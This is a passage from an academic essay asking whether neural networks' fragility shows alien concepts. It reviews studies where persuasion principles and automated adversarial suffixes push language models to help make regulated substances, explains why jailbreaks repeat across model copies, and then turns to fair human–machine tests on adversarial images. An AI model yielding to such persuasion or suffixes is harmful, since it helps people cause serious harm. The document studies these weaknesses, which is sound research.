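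If language models were susceptible to the same pressures as people, that would seem to support the human-fallibility reply. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested classic persuasion techniques on GPT-4o mini. Across 28,000 conversations, the techniques raised its compliance with objectionable requests from 33.4% to 72.1%.

The same group then ran a larger study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), on three models that reason before answering: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked each model for help making six regulated substances. For each of seven principles, such as authority or shared identity, they compared a prompt that used the principle with a similar one that didn't. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt version, or 126,000 in all.

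Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose for all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The requests were also harder, so the smaller overall effect doesn't necessarily mean that newer models resist persuasion better. The models sometimes detected the attempt, and one model's reasoning included a remark that the user was trying to butter it up.

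The researchers call this susceptibility "parahuman". They suggest that models learn it from human writing, in which people defer to experts and return favours, and from training that rewards agreeable answers. That seems plausible, but the experiment included no people, so it can't show that the models respond to the same degree as people or for the same reasons.

The details raise some doubts about how human the pattern is. Commitment, which involves getting agreement to a milder request before making the real one, had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%. A person who has said yes once may comply again to seem consistent, whereas a language model may comply because it is continuing the pattern of the conversation so far.

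Compliance rates for the supposedly neutral prompts also ranged from 19% to 57%, depending on which principle they were written to match, even though the models and substances were the same. That 38-point spread is more than twice the average effect of persuasion. People respond to framing too, but the models' compliance seems to depend at least as much on incidental features of the prompt as on social pressure.

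Other techniques transfer less well. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which retreating from a large request to a smaller one, a standard trick on people, was among the weakest ways to persuade a model. It concludes that researchers have to test each human tendency separately, in each model.

Some of the tactics that sway people also sway models. This overlap gives the human-fallibility reply only limited support, because giving in to flattery reveals little about a person's or a model's concept of harm. But it does show that models fail in some of the same ways people do.

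### Strings that mean nothing to people

The meaningless strings that attackers find by automated search are harder to match with anything human. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, found that strings made for one model or request often worked on others, though very unevenly. They tested four small open models from 2023 and 2024, so their results show that models of that kind remain vulnerable after safety training, but not how often such strings work on today's leading systems.

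Their results also suggest that the strings don't work mainly through meaning. When a string worked on one request, a second request's similarity in meaning only weakly predicted whether the string would work there too. The string's effect on the model's internal tendency to refuse was a better predictor, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model often still classifies a request as harmful during a jailbreak.

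Two possible human equivalents differ from these attacks. Flashing lights can cause seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy without giving them a reason to do anything, but a seizure disables someone and doesn't make them carry out an attacker's request. A few notes of a jingle can bring a brand to mind, but only after an advertiser has taught people the association, while the attackers in these experiments didn't have to teach the models anything.

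Wichmann and Geirhos doubt that human vision has any equivalent of adversarial examples, though Elsayed and colleagues found that adversarial images slightly swayed people who had little time to look. There seems to be no comparable experiment for language, and no documented case of a nonsense phrase that makes ordinary people do what they would otherwise refuse to do.

A defender of the human-fallibility reply could say that such phrases exist and that we haven't found them, but this is speculation. A better defence, which has some evidence behind it, is that the strings mostly bypass the model's concept of harm rather than reveal a strange one. But a conscientious person refuses to help a poisoner because of the harm, so to stop them refusing, you would have to change what they believe or care about. If gibberish can switch off a model's refusal while the model still represents the request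 as harmful, the link between recognising harm and refusing is much weaker than in such a person. A defender who argues this way therefore concedes that the model's reluctance might be very unlike a person's, even if its concept of harm is fairly human.

### One exploit, many targets

Manipulation also differs in how often an attacker can repeat it. All copies of a model have the same parameters, so a jailbreak that works on one should work about equally well on the rest. Many systems also start each conversation with no memory of the last. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

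1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At the average success rate of 35.3% for neutral prompts, two attempts would have a 58% chance of success, which is better than one attempt with persuasion, and five would have an 89% chance. The true figures would be lower, because the average includes requests that the models almost always refuse. But an official who had refused the same bribe four times would remember it, and might well have called the police.

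People differ from one another, learn from being cheated and warn their friends. That makes any one trick less reliable, but a swindler doesn't need it to be reliable. A fraudulent message that reaches ten million people and fools one in 10,000 still has a thousand victims. Political campaigns already send billions of text messages in each election cycle, according to Hackenburg and colleagues.

A manipulator may not need to know much about each target, either. The opponent that reordered the shapes worked without any information about the player. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes one study that found personalised messages significantly more persuasive and another that found only a small benefit. If the benefit is small, a propagandist can send nearly the same text to everyone.

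Forgetting can also work against the attacker, who usually has to repeat a jailbreak in the next conversation, whereas a person may stay persuaded for a while. In the policy experiments, the AI systems' effect on people who answered a later survey fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Developers can also fix a known weakness in every copy of a model at once, which nobody can do for a population that has fallen for a rumour.

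These differences matter a great deal for safety, but they aren't differences in concepts. Suppose a swindler could make a million copies of an ordinary person just before a phone call and try a new script on each copy. He would probably find one that worked and could then use it on all the others, even though the person's concepts were as human as anyone's. Language models are so easy to exploit in bulk in large part because we can copy them and reset their memory, and a model with entirely human concepts would have the same problem.

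## What would a fair comparison of human and network fragility require?

A swindler who could try a million scripts on copies of one person would succeed mostly because of the conditions of the attack. Experiments on altered pictures have a similar problem, because they rarely test people and networks under the same conditions.

Psychologists distinguish competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when it has to use that knowledge. Firestone (2020) applies this distinction to neural networks in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" performs badly but knows the right form, whereas one who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge itself.

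Psychologists change the test to find out which kind of failure they are looking at. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so the dropping probably comes from poor control of their hands. Sometimes the subject still fails the new test. Researchers suspected that only the wrong vocal tract kept chimpanzees from learning English, so they raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words but never the grammar.

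The claim that networks have alien concepts is about their competence, while an adversarial example is an instance of their performance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to the question of how researchers can fairly compare language models with people.

### How a fairer test can change the result

Firestone describes three ways to make a test fairer. Researchers can give the machine human limits, as Elsayed and colleagues did with their model of the retina. They can give people the machine's limits, as Zhou and Firestone did with their fixed lists of labels. Or they can give each side its own version of the task.

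His example of separate versions comes from *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020). Earlier researchers had cropped photographs or reduced their resolution until most people could no longer name the object. At the last step, the share of people who recognised the object fell by 0.71 on average, while the score of computer vision programs on the same crops fell by only 0.14. The researchers concluded that people use features that the programs lack.

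But they had chosen the crops by testing people. Funke and colleagues instead looked for the smallest crops that a network called BagNet-33 could recognise, and its confidence in the right answer fell by 0.99 at the last step. The network was just as sensitive to small losses as people were, but to different ones. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since 0.71 is an average over people who may each fail at a slightly different point, and 0.99 is the drop in one network's confidence. Still, most of the original contrast seems to have come from using crops chosen by testing people.

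A better test can also reveal a difference that equal scores don't show. Funke and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell whether a drawing contained a closed outline. It was right 99.95% of the time, compared with 88% for people. When the researchers changed the thickness or colour of the lines, the network did little better than guessing. They then trained a network that processed only small patches of each image, and it still reached almost 90%, apparently by detecting the loose end of a short line. The ResNet-50 didn't seem to rely on that cue, but the result shows that a system can do well on this task without following an outline all the way round.

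It is hard to know when a test is fair enough. Firestone's example of a deep difference was judging whether two shapes are the same, which small networks failed to learn from a million examples but people learn from a handful. Funke and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 already trained on ordinary photographs could learn such tasks from 28,000 examples. Firestone considered that kind of solution inefficient, and with only 1,000 examples the network did worse on these tasks than on spatial ones. But adults have a lifetime of visual experience, and nobody knows how many examples a person without it would need. A difference that remains after a fair test is therefore evidence against only the explanations that the testers thought of.

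### Errors that come from the processing

Some errors may have little to do with the object in the picture. After Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks use predictive patterns that people can't see, researchers argued over whether such patterns are real features of the world or noise. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, Buckner (2020) adds a third possibility, that some are artefacts, which are systematic patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world.

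One of his examples is the Doppler effect, in which a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn hasn't changed. Another is the Gibbs phenomenon, which appears when someone approximates a signal with a sudden jump by adding up smooth waves. The sum overshoots next to the jump, and adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but doesn't remove it. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal there. A network also transforms its input many times, so it could easily produce patterns that are both predictive and misleading.

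This matters because we already excuse people for such errors. We don't think a listener who hears the pitch drop has an alien concept of a horn, and Buckner counts perceptual illusions as artefacts too. If the static added to the panda image exploits an artefact, treating the network's error as proof of an alien concept would be a double standard. However, people can learn to discount an artefact, and most image classifiers cannot.

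Buckner also warns against dismissing everything that people can't see. Many animals have four types of colour receptor and see real contrasts in a bird's plumage that most people miss. To separate artefacts from real patterns, he suggests analysing the same data with many differently built systems, because a feature that turns up in all of them is less likely to be an artefact. The recognisable patterns that Menn and colleagues found by averaging over 270 networks pass a version of this test. Whatever the averaging removed could be an artefact or a real pattern that only some networks use.

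### Nine conditions

The table lists conditions that experiments often leave unequal between humans and networks. The third column shows whether the usual practice overstates human or network robustness.

| Condition | Usual practice | Side it favours | Possible repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access to internals | The attacker has the network's gradient but not the person's | People | Attack both using only their answers |
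| Number of attempts | Thousands against a network, few or none against a person | People | Allow the same number of answers from each |
| Viewing time | Some experiments show pictures for less than a tenth of a second | Networks | Test people at several durations |
| Answer options | People choose from a few labels, networks from up to 1,000 | People | Use one list, with a "can't tell" option |
| Image resolution | The network gets exact pixel values, while people look at a screen | People, unless the pictures are tiny | Blur the network's input and use large pictures |
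| Size of the change | A limit on pixel values | People, if the change is in detail they can't see | Set the limit by what people can detect |
| One observer or a group | The attack fits one network, but the human result is an average | People | Attack individuals on both sides |
| Memory between trials | The network starts afresh, while people remember earlier pictures | People | Never repeat a picture |
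| Correct label | The original label stays in force after the attack | People, if only the network is attacked | Have other people check the altered picture |

Brief viewing favours networks because people can't look again, but unlimited viewing favours people over a classifier that processes each picture only once. A long list of labels hurts the network partly because the standard list of 1,000 contains more than a hundred dog breeds, so the network can be marked wrong for confusing two breeds when a person only has to say "dog". But if the list has no "can't tell" option, people have to pick a label even for meaningless static, which can make them look more like networks than they are.

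Firestone points out that an ordinary screen can't show the smallest perturbations, so a person looking at it never receives them. A visibility test like the one by Guo and colleagues would give a fairer limit on the size of the change.

Averaging across people can hide a weakness. Suppose each of 50 people would badly misread one altered picture, a different picture for each person. Each picture would then fool only 2% of the group, and the experiment would seem to show that people are robust.

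The last condition can make human error impossible by definition. If the majority's answer counts as correct, the majority is never wrong, even when everybody shares an illusion. Buckner calls the wider tendency to score other minds against an inflated picture of human ability "anthropofabulation", and he argues in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that it threatens comparisons between people and networks.

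Most of these practices favour people, so published comparisons probably exaggerate how much more robust human vision is, though the true gap may still be large.

### The cost of searching one person

The number of attempts is the hardest condition to equalise. An attacker without a gradient has to learn from the target's answers, and 10,000 answers for one picture is realistic. Reznik and colleagues made each of their controversial stimuli with searches that could test 22 candidates in each of 500 rounds, or 11,000 in all. A person who takes two seconds per answer would need 5.6 hours without a break to give 10,000 answers for one picture.

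People also answer inconsistently, so the attacker may have to repeat each question. Asking each one 20 times brings the total to 111 hours, and the measurement is still rough. If a person is equally likely to say "dog" or "cat", the share of "dog" in 20 answers typically misses the true value by 0.5/√20, or about 11 percentage points. If each step of the search improves the result by only a point or two, the measured differences between steps would be mostly noise.

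A gradient gives an attacker far more information than a choice between two labels does. For a 224 by 224 colour picture, one gradient shows which way to change each of 150,528 values, while the choice gives at most one bit.

This is why the failure to find human adversarial examples is weak evidence that none exist. Suppose a reader starts at even odds, and the searches so far had only a 1% chance of finding an example if any existed. Their failure should lower the reader's probability that such examples exist from 50% to only 49.7%. If the searches had had a 90% chance of finding one, the probability would fall to 9%.

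Networks would have passed the kind of test that people have been given. Random noise caused no errors in the digit networks of Szegedy and colleagues, so a researcher who could test them only with random noise would have called them robust.

Sharing the search among many people would make it practical, but would reveal only the weaknesses that people have in common, not the individual ones that Kriegeskorte suggested in *Deep Neural Networks* (2015). To find those, an attacker would have to question the same person for all 111 hours, while that person got tired, learned and grew suspicious.

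Wichmann and Geirhos's argument from shape doesn't depend on these searches. The evolution of camouflage has also been a kind of natural search, with predators' eyes as the test for millions of years. It has produced insects that look like leaves, and anyone can understand mistaking one for a leaf. But an insect can't adjust the light from its body pixel by pixel, so camouflage is weak evidence about the finest changes.

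### Checking the correct label

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked whether attacked pictures still fit their original labels. They trained networks of many sizes on CIFAR-10 and predicted from the results that robust accuracy would level off at about 90% as computing power grew. Their best network reached 73.71% at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

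That network got 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test pictures wrong. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then classified those pictures. The three people did about 25% worse on them than on the unaltered versions. Bartoldson and colleagues judged a picture valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By that standard, 727 were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, and the rest were unclear.

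Most of the people also made the same mistake in roughly 11% of the network's errors, and another 17% of its errors were on pictures with no clear subject. We would expect an imperfect concept to produce the shared errors. The other 72% were on pictures that at least some raters could still read correctly, so those errors need another explanation.

Wrong labels also explain about a third of the apparent human advantage. If people would get every attacked picture right, the network would be 26 points behind them. Bartoldson and colleagues instead estimate that people would average 90.46%, which reduces the gap to about 17 points. Their estimate assumes that people would make no errors on the pictures that the network got right. Without the invalid pictures, the scores are 96.46% for people and 79.49% for the network, and the gap is still about 17 points.

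Three raters from the research team are a small and unusual sample, and they looked at pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels. The attack also targeted only the network. Bartoldson and colleagues note that their figures don't represent how people would do under an attack designed to fool them.

### The same masks for people and models

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) made several other conditions more equal in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They laid a pattern of geometric shapes over photographs at three levels of opacity, up to about half. The pattern was plainly visible and designed without gradients. Six people and five models chose from the same ten labels, and the people had no time limit.

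People scored above 93% at every level of mask opacity. At the highest opacity, even the best models got only about 87% of the pictures right. An ordinary ResNet-50 did badly from the lightest mask onwards, but it came close to human accuracy after training on pictures with a similar mask. A separate test suggests that it had learned something narrow, because training on masks helped with new shapes but not with new colours.

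A gap therefore remains when people and models have the same answer options and the attacker has no access to the models' internals, though it is modest for the best models. The comparison still favours people in one respect, because Zimmerli and colleagues chose this mask for having been the most effective against some of their models. As with the cropped photographs, a mask chosen to be hard for people might have given a different result. The human figures are also rough, since each person saw only 25 pictures per level and one mistake lowers their score by 4 percentage points.

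### An experiment that could separate the hypotheses

A better experiment would run the same search on individual people and individual networks, then test each one on the inputs found for the others. The following design would cover most of the conditions in the table.

A computer draws pictures of animals from three-dimensional models, so the correct label doesn't depend on a vote. The search can adjust about 20 settings, such as lighting, camera angle, background and coat pattern, but not the animal's shape. The pose and the individual animal change every time, so nobody sees the same picture twice. Twenty people and 20 networks choose from ten animals or "can't tell", and people see each picture for 200 milliseconds. The networks have different designs and were trained on at least two collections of pictures.

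The search collects 2,000 answers from one target to find settings that make it name the wrong animal. Five searches take a person 5.6 hours, spread over several days, so 20 people need 111 hours in total. A single noisy search over pixels might take that long for one picture.

The researchers also need to run the search on networks whose answers they have made as inconsistent as a person's. If the search finds nothing that fools these networks, its failure on people wouldn't be evidence that people are harder to fool. A separate group of people then needs to study each successful picture for as long as they like, and the researchers should discard any in which this group can't recognise the animal.

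Researchers then test each remaining weakness on all the other people and networks and record how often they choose the same wrong animal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that weaknesses found in one person mislead other people 30% of the time and networks 25% of the time, and that weaknesses found in networks mislead people about as often as they mislead other networks. That would favour the view that networks' concepts are imperfect rather than alien, since people and networks would be making the same errors for apparently similar reasons.

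Figures of 30% within each group and 3% between them would favour the claim that networks have alien concepts, provided that the gap persisted when the networks received blurred pictures and that networks trained on different collections shared weaknesses with one another. With 100 weaknesses from people, each percentage would be uncertain by roughly 5 points, which is precise enough to distinguish 25% from 3% but not 25% from 30%.

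Several results would favour neither hypothesis. If weaknesses didn't carry over even between observers of the same kind, that would support Kriegeskorte's suggestion about individual observers, and the errors would be weak evidence about anyone's concepts. If blurring closed the gap, the gap was probably due to a difference in what the eye and the network take in. If networks shared weaknesses only when they had learned from the same pictures, the shared weaknesses probably came from their training data. And if the search succeeded on the inconsistent networks but failed on people, that would show that people are harder to fool in this way, but not whether the networks' concepts are imperfect or alien.
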